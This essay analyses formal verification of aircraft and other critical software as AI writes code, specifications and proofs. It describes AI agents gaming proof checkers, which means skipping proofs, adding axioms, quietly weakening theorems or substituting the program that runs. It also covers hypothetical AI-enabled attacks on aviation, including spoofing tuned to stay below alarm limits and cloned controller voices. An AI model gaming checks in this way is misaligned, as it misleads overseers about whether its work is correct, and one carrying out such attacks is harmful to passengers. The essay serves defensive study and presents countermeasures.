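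Spoofing alone need not cause a crash, because airliners have other ways to navigate. An inertial reference unit, for example, calculates the aircraft's position from its movement and needs no outside signal. Its estimate drifts, so the software has to tolerate some disagreement with the satellite position. Suppose the software allows that disagreement to grow by one nautical mile per hour. A receiver that breaks down will probably jump by more than that and trigger an alarm. An attacker who knows the limit can shift the false position by 0.9 nautical miles per hour, putting it 2.7 nautical miles off after three hours without triggering an alarm.

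### How AI could use these routes

AI caused none of these events. They support premise 2, and they show that faults outside the software can reach the controls or the crew. Premise 3 also requires AI to be able to cause similar faults. These are some hypothetical ways:

| Route | AI makes a mistake | AI, or someone using it, tries to cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded data | A tool that prepares engine data leaves out a value | An agent alters a navigation file on an airline's server |
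| Maintenance | An assistant gives a mechanic the wrong part number | A forged service record hides a repair that nobody made |
| Air traffic control | Speech recognition mishears an altitude | A cloned voice gives a false instruction over the radio |
| Satellite navigation | A learned filter rejects genuine signals | Software adjusts a spoofing signal to avoid the aircraft's checks |
| Other aircraft | A drone fails to avoid an airliner | Someone sends a drone into the approach path |

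The cases in the middle column don't require AI to have special abilities, only people to act on its output without checking it. Aviation already has defences against such mistakes, because people make them too. A second mechanic inspects critical work, and pilots read back a controller's instructions. These defences work best when the two people make different mistakes. If the mechanic and the inspector both ask the same language model for the part number, they may both get the same wrong answer, a common-cause failure that the airline's procedures don't cover.

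It is hard to judge how much AI adds to the risk of these attacks. Someone with a radio transmitter could imitate an air traffic controller without AI, and someone with access to an airline's server could alter a file. AI may reduce the skill and time required, but it doesn't automatically provide the transmitter or the server access. Engineers can also block some attacks, for example by requiring a digital signature on every navigation file and proving that the aircraft accepts no file without one. An attacker then has to steal the signing key or alter the file before anyone signs it.

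Premise 3 is therefore true of aviation in general, but engineers can make it false for particular routes to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby add a route that analysts may overlook, the system that distributes updates. They cite the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world. An airline that used an AI service for maintenance or flight planning would similarly depend on that service's updates.

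### Chance faults and attackers

The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is about accidents. In effect, each flight draws its circumstances at random, and the target requires dangerous ones to come up very rarely. An attacker doesn't draw at random. The bug in Lean's runtime that the Claude agent found while testing lean-zip is a good illustration. The memory calculation wrapped round only when the requested size was one of the 24 largest 64-bit integers. If damage to a file had filled that field with random bits, the chance of hitting one of the 24 would have been:

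> 24 / 2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 770 quadrillion

The agent was looking for faults and found this one within a day. Anyone who knows about the bug can trigger it on the first attempt by choosing one of the 24 values.

Attackers also undermine calculations that assume failures are independent. Suppose each of three airspeed sensors gives a wrong reading in one flight hour out of 10,000. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong in the same hour is about 3 × (1 / 10,000)², or 3 in 100 million. But an attacker who can falsify one sensor can probably falsify the others, so the probability of two false readings is close to the probability of one. Bad weather can also make several sensors fail together, such as when ice blocks airspeed probes, but engineers can study how often that happens.

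A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, accumulates a billion flight hours in about 57 years. Random failures at the target rate of one per billion flight hours would therefore destroy about one aircraft in that time. But an attack that works against one aircraft may work on the same day against every other aircraft with the same software.

An attack is still not certain, because the attacker needs access, knowledge and a motive, and people will never exploit most weaknesses. Some dangerous faults are also useless to an attacker. For example, nobody can aim a cosmic ray at a chosen bit in an aircraft's computer. But past flights without an attack are weak evidence that the next one will be free of attack, because attackers can learn and an easier way of searching for faults can make a previously unnoticed weakness widely known.

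Safety engineers specify the most severe rare natural event that a system must survive. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a design basis event and give the example of the largest credible tsunami at a nuclear plant. The equivalent for security is a design basis threat, which specifies who the attacker is and what they can do. It leaves out threats that people dismiss as incredible and threats that nobody has imagined. The designers of the Little Bird helicopter's software made a similar choice when they protected it against malicious camera software but not against someone using an operator's stolen identity.

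Proofs have an advantage over statistics here, because an attacker gains nothing by searching the inputs that a theorem covers. The attacker does better to look for a false assumption, and a published list of assumptions like seL4's helps attackers as well as defenders. Publishing the list is still better, because defenders have to know which assumptions to protect.

### Proposals to extend the proof to the world

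One response to harm from outside the model is to include more in the model. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed controlling advanced AI by requiring proofs about the systems it runs on and the machines it can use. Dalrymple and others developed a related idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Bloomfield and Rushby describe the method's three parts as a formal safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier has to show that these effects stay within the specification.

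In an aircraft, an AI system might propose a flight path along with a proof that the path stays clear of terrain and within the aircraft's structural limits. A small trusted program, often called a gatekeeper, checks the proof and passes the path to the autopilot only if the proof is valid. The gatekeeper relies only on the proof, so the check works no matter how complicated or malicious the AI system is.

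Critics of these proposals point to NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the landing software would not cause it to fail. Their proof did not cover the physics of the landing or the effects of a defective transistor in the computer. The critics add that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure.

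These figures are easy to misread. Out of 100 missions, 50 would fail, and software would be to blame for 20 per cent of those 50, which is 10. Perfect software would leave 40 failures:

| | Ordinary software | Perfect software |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caused by software | 10 | 0 |
| Other failures | 40 | 40 |
| Successful missions | 50 | 60 |

So 80 per cent of the failures would remain, as the critics say, but ten more missions in every hundred would succeed. The calculation assumes that each failure has a single cause. The figures are also rough. The failure rate of one half includes the first attempts in the 1960s, so it is a poor estimate for a modern lander. The share due to software depends on how an analyst classifies each loss. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 after ground software supplied thruster data in imperial units where the navigators expected metric. One analyst might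 count that as a software failure and another as a failure of communication between teams.

The critics could make a stronger case about aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby write that investigators have traced every accident of a modern aircraft to requirements that nobody had properly validated, and none to a failure of verification. This is a sweeping claim, and Seville fits it only if the lack of a check for calibration data counts as a missing requirement. If the claim is even roughly right, perfect verification of existing aircraft software would have prevented almost no past accidents. But this record can't show how much verification would contribute to machine-written code.

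Hatfield-Dodds, who works on software testing tools, argues that a world model moves the problem without solving it. He supports formal verification as one method among several and broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he objects to claims that verification could replace other work on AI safety.

Bloomfield and Rushby list eight steps that engineers follow to develop critical systems, and find only three of them in the proposal: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system. They object most to the absence of hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most difficult steps and the most likely to go wrong. They acknowledge that the missing steps may be implicit.

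To prove that a flight path is safe, the gatekeeper's world model also needs current data, including the aircraft's position and weight and the wind speed and direction. These measurements come from the same sensors and data files that can already be wrong. Even a perfect proof applies only to a particular design, so someone must inspect the aircraft to establish that it was built and maintained to that design.

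### How supporters of the proposals reply

Supporters of these proposals reply that they want engineers to design systems whose important properties are easy to prove. They say critics are attacking a more ambitious plan, which is to prove things about arbitrary machines in an arbitrary world. For example, it is far easier to prove things about the limiter than about a neural network that sends it commands. Engineers can also make hardware simple enough to model by adding sensors or restricting how parts connect.

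They also prefer narrow properties. The dispute over DNA synthesis machines, which print genetic material to order, shows how much easier a narrow property can be to prove. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and estimated that this would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Supporters say they meant something far simpler, in which experts would list the permitted sequences and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. For an aircraft, the first version is like proving that the flight is safe, while the second is like proving that the autopilot accepts only routes on an approved list, which engineers could do with existing methods.

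With the narrower property, the experts who draw up the list still have to answer the difficult question, and they can make mistakes. This is often an improvement, though, because experts can take months to examine a route before anyone flies it, while a program in the aircraft has to decide immediately.

Supporters specify what kind of attacker a proof covers. If an attacker can act only through the aircraft's data connections, a proof about the software that handles those connections may be enough. If the attacker can open the avionics bay, the proof needs a model of the hardware and of what the attacker can do to it. HACMS showed that protecting against attacks through data connections is practical, at least for one helicopter. Supporters concede that no proof can prevent physical failures, so they aim to limit how likely such failures are and how much damage they cause.

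The two sides also disagree about how far engineering models can be trusted. Supporters point out that every branch of engineering has precise models, tested in many experiments. Critics answer that each model works only in its own area, and that engineers add large margins for whatever the models omit. The factor of 1.5 for the tail in the limiter example is one such margin. Both sides are right about the tail. The formula for the force is good enough to support a useful proof, but nobody would accept a tail only as strong as the formula requires.

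Supporters and critics disagree less about AI's contribution. Supporters expect AI to make proofs take little work, and the xv6 project supports this expectation. But people still designed the project's main specifications, which fits the critics' view that modelling and specification are now the slow part.

### Protecting a program and protecting everyone else

Even for software that doesn't interact with the physical world, proving that a program never harms anything else is much harder than proving that it resists attack. Engineers can prove that it resists attack because they have the whole program and can consider every input it might receive. But suppose an airline uses an AI agent to file flight plans. Its developers could prove that every plan is in the correct format, but they can't rule out that a valid plan will trigger an unknown bug in an air traffic control computer, because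 they don't have that computer's code.

On 28 August 2023, one valid flight plan shut down the UK's automatic system for processing flight plans. The route included two waypoints with the same name, thousands of miles apart. The main system couldn't process the plan and stopped. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and stopped too. Nobody was hurt, but the failure stranded or delayed hundreds of thousands of passengers. An AI agent could trigger a fault like this by accident if it submitted many unusual routes, or deliberately if it searched for one.

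The two properties differ in what "every" refers to:

- The program resists attack: for every input, this program behaves as specified.
- The program is harmless: for every system it might affect, that system stays safe whatever this program sends.

The second statement covers systems that nobody has listed, including some that don't exist yet, so a proof about the flight-planning agent alone can't establish it.

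Engineers can divide the proof between the airline and the air traffic control provider. The airline proves that its agent sends only plans that meet a published standard, and the provider proves that its computer can process every such plan. Together the two proofs rule out the failure of 2023, as long as both sides interpret the standard in the same way. Contracts between the parts of a single aircraft already work this way. Between organisations, every provider that the agent can reach has to complete its own proof. A provider with old, unverified software remains exposed even if the airline has verified its agent carefully.

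The work can't be divided the same way when people are involved. A controller has no formal specification, so an airline can't prove that its agent will never send a message that misleads a controller. The airline can restrict what the agent may send, for example to standard phrases, but this makes the agent less useful.

### Which premises each side rejects

Nobody in this dispute rejects premise 1. Supporters of the world-model proposals accept the part of premise 2 that says safety depends on sensors, hardware and people, but they deny that these have to stay outside the model. They also expect to make premise 3 false for particular routes by placing a gatekeeper on each one. Critics accept all three premises and doubt that a world model can be accurate enough to change the conclusion.

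The cases above favour the supporters when harm can arise in a single, well-understood way. Engineers can model one flipped bit, one faulty air-data unit or one missing calibration file, and prove that the aircraft tolerates it. Covering every way that harm can arise is harder, and here the cases favour the critics. Before each event, the people responsible had left the relevant fault out of their requirements or had not protected against it adequately. A larger model would have helped only if it had included that fault.

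## When AI writes the code, the specification and the proof

Critics and supporters of world models both expect AI to reduce the work needed to produce proofs, and it already has. Verifying the seL4 kernel took roughly twenty person-years (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-QED*). In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had helped to verify the core encryption code of the messaging app Signal in four weeks. Language models wrote most of that proof, and they make confident mistakes. Engineers who want to use such proofs for flight software need to know why these mistakes don't invalidate the proofs and what people still have to check.

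### The generate-check-repair loop

AI systems usually find proofs by trial and error. A language model drafts a program and a proof, a proof checker accepts or rejects them, and the model uses the error messages to try again.

Suppose the elevator needs a limit on how fast it moves as well as on how far. A function takes the elevator's present angle p and the commanded angle u, and returns the next angle y. Engineers specify that whenever p is between -25 and 25:

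- y is between -25 and 25.
- y differs from p by at most 2.

The model's first draft is:

```
next(p, u):
    return p + clip(u - p, -2, 2)
```

Here clip(a, low, high) returns a, or the nearer limit if a is outside the range. The loop might then go like this:

| Attempt | What the model submits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The draft above, with a proof | Rejected: p + 2 ≤ 25 doesn't follow from p ≤ 25 |
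| 2 | A program that first clips u to between -25 and 25, calls the result v, and moves from p toward v | Rejected: the program is right, but the proof never uses the fact that v ≤ 25 |
| 3 | The same program, with the missing step in the proof | Accepted |

The first rejection exposes a real bug (the draft returns 26 when p is 24 and u is 30), while the second exposes only a gap in the proof.

*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind. One agent turns a written requirement into a plan, another writes the program in Rocq's programming language, and another writes the theorems and their proofs. When Rocq rejects something, the system sends the responsible agent the error and the facts that remain to be proved. After a set number of failed repairs, the agent compares the theorem, the program and the definitions with the original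 requirement and rewrites any that seem wrong. If the new attempt also fails, the system asks a person for help.

Detailed error messages may matter a great deal. Fang and Xiong gave the same task to a version of their system that used Dafny, a language with an automatic prover. The prover kept running out of time without showing where the difficulty was, and after 30 minutes the agent had 2,070 lines of code but no complete proof. The Rocq version finished within the same time limit. Each tool was run only once, so this is weak evidence about the tools in general.

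There is better evidence that the feedback itself is necessary. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested FORGE, their pipeline for generating Java code for safety-critical machines, on three robot controllers. One controller drives a small ground robot, one keeps an underwater vehicle from colliding with things, and one searches for chemical leaks. Three formal tools check each program, and the researchers varied which error messages the model received:

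| Feedback the model received | Runs | Runs that passed every formal check |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the first draft was final | 30 | 0 |
| Errors from compiling the code and extracting a model from it | 15 | 0 |
| The same, plus errors from the formal tools | 15 | 15 |

The successful runs needed two or three drafts, and the number of drafts didn't grow with the number of requirements. The programs were short, at 221 to 618 lines.

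### Why an untrusted author can produce a trustworthy theorem

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can multiply 97 by 89 to confirm that they are factors of 8,633, without trusting the person who found them. A proof checker similarly confirms each step by fixed rules, regardless of how the author thought of it.

An extreme case came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. A day later, Lean's developers said they had run it through the checker and had "full confidence" in it. Experts still had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly and that the proof relied on no hidden assumptions, as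 International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

Even if a proof checker makes no mistakes, it gives less assurance about an aircraft than about the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have known the hypothesis since 1859, and its statement fits in a sentence. The specification of a new aircraft's elevator software is much longer, and only a few people may ever have read it.

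The checker also has to be sound, which Lean's bugs of 2026 show is not automatic. But an author can often get a misleading result from a perfectly sound checker. *RAIN* (2026), which presents a system for writing Rocq proofs, warns that an agent can pass Rocq's checks after changing the theorem, skipping its proof or adding new axioms. For the elevator function, the shortcuts might look like this:

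| Shortcut | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the proof | End it with Rocq's "Admitted" or Lean's "sorry", which let the file through with the theorem unproved | Reject files that rely on these commands |
| Add an axiom | Declare without proof that p + 2 is never above 25 | Accept only a short list of standard axioms |
| Change the theorem | Add the condition that p is between -23 and 23 | Compare the theorem with a copy saved beforehand |
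| Run a different program | Prove one function, then tell Lean to execute another in its place | Forbid the command that does this |

The changed theorem is the hardest to spot by eye, because the extra condition looks harmless. The faulty first draft passes under that condition, since p + 2 can't exceed 25 if p is at most 23. But if p is 23 and the pilot keeps asking for 30 degrees, the draft returns 25 and then 27.

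Several projects now include these defences. *RAIN* saves the theorem before the agent starts and rejects the result if the theorem's wording has changed. *AXLE* (2026), a service that checks Lean proofs, allows only three axioms from Lean's standard library. *Maestro* (2026) instructs its coding agent not to alter the specification or substitute another implementation. An agent could ignore that instruction, so separate software should check that it complied.

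Engineers also need to know that the proof applies to the program they run. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and others, lets someone confirm which language model produced a given reply. It has a slow verifier in Lean, which the proofs cover, and a fast one in C++ for daily use. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. The team still doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe the same system, and it advises people to read the Lean statements themselves.

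### The main results of 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported proofs about 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. An entry point is where outside data enters the code, such as a function that opens an image. Developers already had fuzz tests for these entry points. Fuzz tests feed a function large numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned the tests into specifications and proved that the code would not crash under stated conditions, as RBC-Ukraine reported. The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V processors, and Rocq checked them.

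Claude also found hundreds of bugs, repaired some and proved the repaired versions. One was a counter that could fall below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination that random testing would seldom try. Others included a flaw in the widely used XML parser libexpat and an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of file operations.

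The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, in a model of Linux. They also have the same limits as the fuzz tests, because "never crashes" is a weak specification. Lim and colleagues argue that a fuzz test is the wrong starting point for a proof because engineers also have to specify how other software will use the code. Many libraries require calls in a certain order, such as opening a file before reading it. Their agents extract these rules from code and documentation, then write them as formal statements about sequences of calls.

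Even so, aircraft makers already need something close to this work. An agent that could prove most of Astrée's alarms false would save Airbus's engineers a lot of effort, and it would not need a specification of how the aircraft should fly.

DeepMind's AlphaProof Code went further with the messaging app Signal. Libnanews' *Signal* describes proofs about libsignal, the app's encryption library, as compiled for 64-bit ARM processors running Linux. The proofs cover how two people first agree on a secret key and how the app keeps changing keys during a conversation. Among other things, they show that messages sent before a key is stolen stay secret. They rely on unproved assumptions about the low-level cryptographic functions.

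The proofs contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, 1.2 million lines deal with the protocol and 5.3 million connect it to the binary's individual instructions. About 26,000 lines of specification and machine description are trusted without proof, or one line for every 250 lines of proof.

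The researchers tested the specification by putting back two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the system proved both altered versions insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove them secure, which might only mean that the agents stopped too soon. It shows that the specification excludes those two bugs, but it is weaker evidence about others because the researchers chose bugs they already knew about.

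Cryptographic libraries have become a favourite subject for this kind of work, partly because published standards already describe what each function should calculate:

- Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean. Agents wrote proofs on their own, but experts still had to design and review the formal versions of the standards.
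- *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an agent connected the contracts of a widely used library to trusted definitions in 11.4 hours, for US$466.99 in fees.
- Coding agents moved CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, according to *CompCert4Lean* (2026). They had a finished proof to work from, so this was easier than starting from nothing.

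Fang and Xiong's main experiment involved the least human work. They gave their system the written descriptions of 47 instructions from the RISC-V manual, and in under 30 minutes it produced a program that imitates a RISC-V processor. Nobody reviewed the code, theorems or proofs. The verified part is 1,859 lines of Rocq, which a translation tool turned into 2,848 lines of C++. The researchers assume the tool is correct. They tested the 88 lines of C++ that connect the program to its surroundings, but did not prove them correct.

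The main differences between these projects are what the agents proved and who was responsible for the specification:

| Project | What the agents proved | Who was responsible for the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | No crashes, under stated conditions | Claude, working from people's fuzz tests |
| AlphaProof Code | Secrecy and authentication in Signal's core protocol | People and AI together; experts reviewed every part |
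| Cryptography in Rust (Ho and colleagues) | Full functional correctness | Experts with AI help, working from published standards |
| RISC-V interpreter | Selected properties of 47 instructions | AI alone, working from the manual |
| FORGE | Contracts and freedom from deadlock | Software templates, working from the generated code |

None of these projects produced certified flight code. FORGE has the closest purpose because its developers had aviation's standards in mind, but they describe the results as evidence toward certification and list much that is missing.

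### How AI-written specifications go wrong

The loop can't correct a weak specification. It would accept a function that always returns p, which satisfies both requirements for the elevator's next angle but never moves the elevator.

In *AutoFraming*, Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026) measured one form of this problem in contracts that language models write for C functions. In their example, a function adds the first two numbers in a list and stores the sum where the caller chooses. An early AI-written contract left out the sum and required only that the function return 0 or -1, its codes for success and failure. The verification tool Frama-C still proved the function correct against that contract.

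A more advanced AI system wrote a better contract, which said that the function changes only the place for the result. Frama-C proved this one too. But suppose the list is 3, 5 and the caller asks the function to store the sum in place of the 5. The function first copies the 3 to that place, then adds the second number in the list, which is now also 3, so it stores 6 instead of 8. The contract should have required the list and the place for the result to be separate.

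Zhou and colleagues then tested their own tool on 84 functions from real systems. The tool works out from the code which areas of memory must not overlap, and it wrote this part of the contract without errors for 78 functions (92.9 per cent). They report a relative improvement of 179 per cent over the best earlier method, which implies that the earlier method got only about a third right, or 28 functions. The comparison comes from the tool's developers and covers just one part of a contract. Still, the earlier method's error rate of two-thirds is high for a part of the contract that other code relies on, and a successful proof didn't reveal the errors.

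Trivial specifications can also come from ordinary software. In an early version of FORGE, the templates for formal statements produced some that were just "true". The formal tools accepted these at once, so a run could have appeared to succeed without proving anything. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates and added an automatic check for such statements, which found none in the later experiments. As they describe it, the check looks for two patterns, so it might miss other trivial statements, such as "0 is less than 1".

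A less obvious weakness of FORGE is that it derives its contracts from the Java code that the language model has just written. If the model writes 52 where the requirement allows 25, the contract may also contain 52, and the proof will succeed because the code matches the contract. A separate check confirms that each requirement has some code identified as implementing it, but not that the code does so correctly.

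The RISC-V interpreter has a similar problem. One instruction, JALR, adds an offset to a stored address, clears the last bit and jumps to the result. Fang and Xiong's program calculates the new address with two helper functions, one that reads the offset as a signed number and one that clears the bit. The main theorem about the address uses the same two helpers:

> Program: new address = clear(register + signed(offset))
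>
> Theorem: new address = clear(register + signed(offset))

The theorem can't reveal a mistake in a helper, because the same mistake would be on both sides. If "signed" returned 4,092 instead of -4 for the 12-bit offset that encodes -4, the proof would still succeed. The agent wrote another theorem stating that the last bit of the new address is always 0, which tests "clear" independently, but the printed example includes no comparable test of "signed".

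Tests might still find the error, and the program passed all 265. But the same language model wrote the tests, so a misreading of the manual could have affected the program, the theorem and the tests. The researchers also ran 98.2 million altered inputs through the program to look for crashes and hangs, but a jump to the wrong address might not cause either.

Fang and Xiong write that a program can't pass verification while violating its specification. This is correct if the checker is sound, but their system also writes the specification and may rewrite a theorem it fails to prove. Rewriting is right when the theorem is wrong, but the system has no independent way to determine whether the theorem or the program is wrong.

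One way to limit the problem is to let the agent write only the intermediate specifications in a proof. In the 11.4-hour project, people fixed the contracts at one end and the trusted definitions at the other, and the agent supplied everything between. With both ends fixed, people don't need to read the part in the middle. When the agent wrote a false intermediate specification, the tools found a counterexample, and it had to correct the mistake. If a specification had been too weak, the agent couldn't have used it to prove the next step.

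Another approach is to check whether a program's code, contract and plain-language description agree. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) mentions Clover, a system that does this because Dafny by itself accepts weakened contracts. The check helps when the three have different errors, but not when the plain-language description is wrong and the code and contract both follow it.

The CLEVER benchmark tests the whole task. For each of 161 programming problems described in plain language, a model must write a formal specification, a Lean program and the proofs. The benchmark compares the model's specification with a hidden one written by people, so a weak specification doesn't count. Wei and colleagues cite a score of about 1 out of 161. The score comes from earlier models and reflects failed proofs as well as poor specifications, so it is a poor guide to what the agents behind the Signal proof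 could do. Still, the hidden specification makes CLEVER a fairer test than asking whether a model can prove a statement it chose itself.

### The cost of a missing rule

An experiment that Anthropic published in December 2026 gives some idea of how much a specification is worth. The researchers took 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where software breaks a rule it should follow, from programs that store data or compress files and images. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code and asked it to find inputs that would trigger the bugs. In some trials they also gave it the rule that the code broke. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports these results:

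| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Symbolic execution (following the code with symbols in place of values) | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |

In an informal proof, the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code is correct, and looks for places where the argument fails. Without the rule, this method missed 13 of the 21 bugs and did worse than reading the code. With the rule, it missed none. The model could evidently reason well enough about all 21 programs, but without the rule it often didn't know what they were supposed to do.

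The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of an ordinary specification. The researchers knew which rule each bug broke and gave the model only that rule, which also indicated where to look. Engineers writing a specification in advance have to think of every rule, including those nobody has broken yet. Some of the finds may also not have required reasoning, because several recent models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025 without seeing any code.

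Newer models are better at inferring the rule. In code review without the rule, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the bugs, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. This is encouraging for rules that a careful reader could work out from the program, such as that a decompressed file should match the original, but less so for flight software, where many of the rules depend on the aircraft. A model might guess from general knowledge that an elevator limit should fall as speed rises, but it can't work out from the code how strong the aircraft's tail is.

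Writing a specification can expose bugs before anyone finishes a proof. Category Labs, which verified the riskiest parts of its blockchain software, says that ordinary AI review missed several bugs that became apparent once its engineers had expressed the system as specifications and statements to prove. Its account, *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, also acknowledges that a proof about a design can miss bugs where the code departs from it.

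### How much people still have to read

Some people expect easier proofs to change how all critical software is made. The verification company Galois argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that finding and repairing bugs faster won't be enough against attackers who use AI, and that AI now makes it possible to prove critical components correct. Slides by Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, quote Son Ho of the Rust cryptography project: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Galois sells verification and Lean FRO promotes its own proof assistant, but the results above support their claim that proofs have become easier to produce.

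Others reply that the work has moved from writing proofs to other tasks. Keles objects that the trusted base is large and people still have to check it. Lim and colleagues describe a shift from how to prove something to what to prove. The DeepMind team agrees, writing in a paper quoted by Tom's Hardware that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

To estimate roughly how much work remains, suppose a careful reader gets through 100 lines an hour and works 40 hours a week. The rate is a guess, but the proportions don't depend on it. ETV Bharat and Tom's Hardware also report that agents flagged one per cent of the codebase for people to review. If that means one per cent of all the Lean code, it comes to 65,000 lines, which would take one reader about 16 weeks.

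| Part of the Signal project | Lines | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted specification and machine description | 26,000 | 260 hours, or 6.5 weeks |
| One per cent of the Lean | 65,000 | 650 hours, or 16 weeks |
| The whole proof | 6.5 million | 65,000 hours, or about 31 years |

A small team could read the trusted lines during a four-week project, while nobody could read the whole proof. But comparing the trusted lines with the proof overstates the method's benefit, because without AI there would have been no proof. Engineers would have reviewed the code instead, so the specification saves them effort only if it is shorter or clearer than the code.

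For flight software, whether a proof saves reviewers any reading depends on how engineers write the specification. In the RISC-V interpreter, the theorems and proofs together take 922 lines, and the program and its data types take 937. The theorems alone are shorter than the program, but perhaps not by much. If an Airbus control program of 200,000 lines needed contracts as long as its code, one person would take 2,000 hours, or about a year, to read them, and just as long to read the code at the same rate. The proof wouldn't save any reading, but it would still be worthwhile because it would find mistakes that a reviewer might miss.

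Engineers can shorten the task in two ways. They can read only the outermost contracts and let agents write the intermediate ones, as in the 11.4-hour project. They can also reuse the description of the processor, since one team's thorough check serves every program that runs on it. The aircraft's own requirements can't be reused this way because they differ between designs.

Galois and Lean FRO are therefore most convincing about properties that are short and apply to nearly every program, such as the absence of run-time errors. Aircraft makers could ask for these proofs on all machine-written code without writing much new specification. Keles and Lim and colleagues are more convincing about the requirements for what the software should make the aircraft do. Those requirements were already the main source of failures when people wrote the code, and they don't become easier to get right when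 proofs take less work.

The number of hours also doesn't show what expertise the reading requires. An expert in Lean can confirm that a formal statement limits the elevator to 25 degrees at 150 knots and to 6.25 degrees at 300, but only someone who knows the aircraft's tail, and who may never have read Lean, can confirm that those limits are right.

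## Neural networks on board

An aerodynamicist can check the limiter's specification because its numbers have a physical meaning, such as the angle the tail can take. The numbers inside a neural network rarely do. A common type of network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or 0 otherwise. Two units are enough to rebuild the original elevator limiter:

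> y = -25 + 1 × max(0, u + 25) - 1 × max(0, u - 25)

If u is 30, the first unit gives 55 and the second gives 5, so y is 25.

A person chose the weights in this example. In training, a program starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs are close to those in a set of examples. If training leaves the first weight at 1.01, then when u is 25, the output is 25.5 degrees, which is over the limit. The code would still do the network's multiplication and addition correctly, and a proof of this would succeed.

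An engineer could spot a wrong weight in a network of two units, but the networks proposed for aircraft have thousands or millions of weights, and none of those weights can be traced to a requirement. Engineers therefore have to prove properties of the network's behaviour as a whole.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that this table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware. For an early prototype, researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

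Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 numbers set during training. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. The network scores five options, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

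Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so a network might give bad advice somewhere between the tested points. A proof can cover a whole region of inputs. For example, one of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked has this form:

- Input condition: the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly toward the drone. The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.
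- Output condition: the advice is not "clear of conflict".

### Splitting units into active and inactive cases

A unit is active when its total is positive and inactive when it outputs 0. Once a solver knows which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. The two-unit limiter has four combinations:

| First unit | Second unit | When this happens | Output |
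|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | u ≤ -25 | -25 |
| Active | Inactive | -25 < u ≤ 25 | u |
| Active | Active | u > 25 | 25 |
| Inactive | Active | Never | None |

These are the same three cases as in the proof of the conventional limiter. With the faulty weight of 1.01, the output in the second row becomes 1.01u + 0.25. This reaches 25.5 when u is 25, so the solver reports u = 25 as a counterexample.

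With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. A solver avoids checking most of them by calculating ranges, as in abstract interpretation. If u is between 0 and 20, for example, the limiter's first unit is always active and its second is always inactive, so the solver doesn't need to split them into separate cases.

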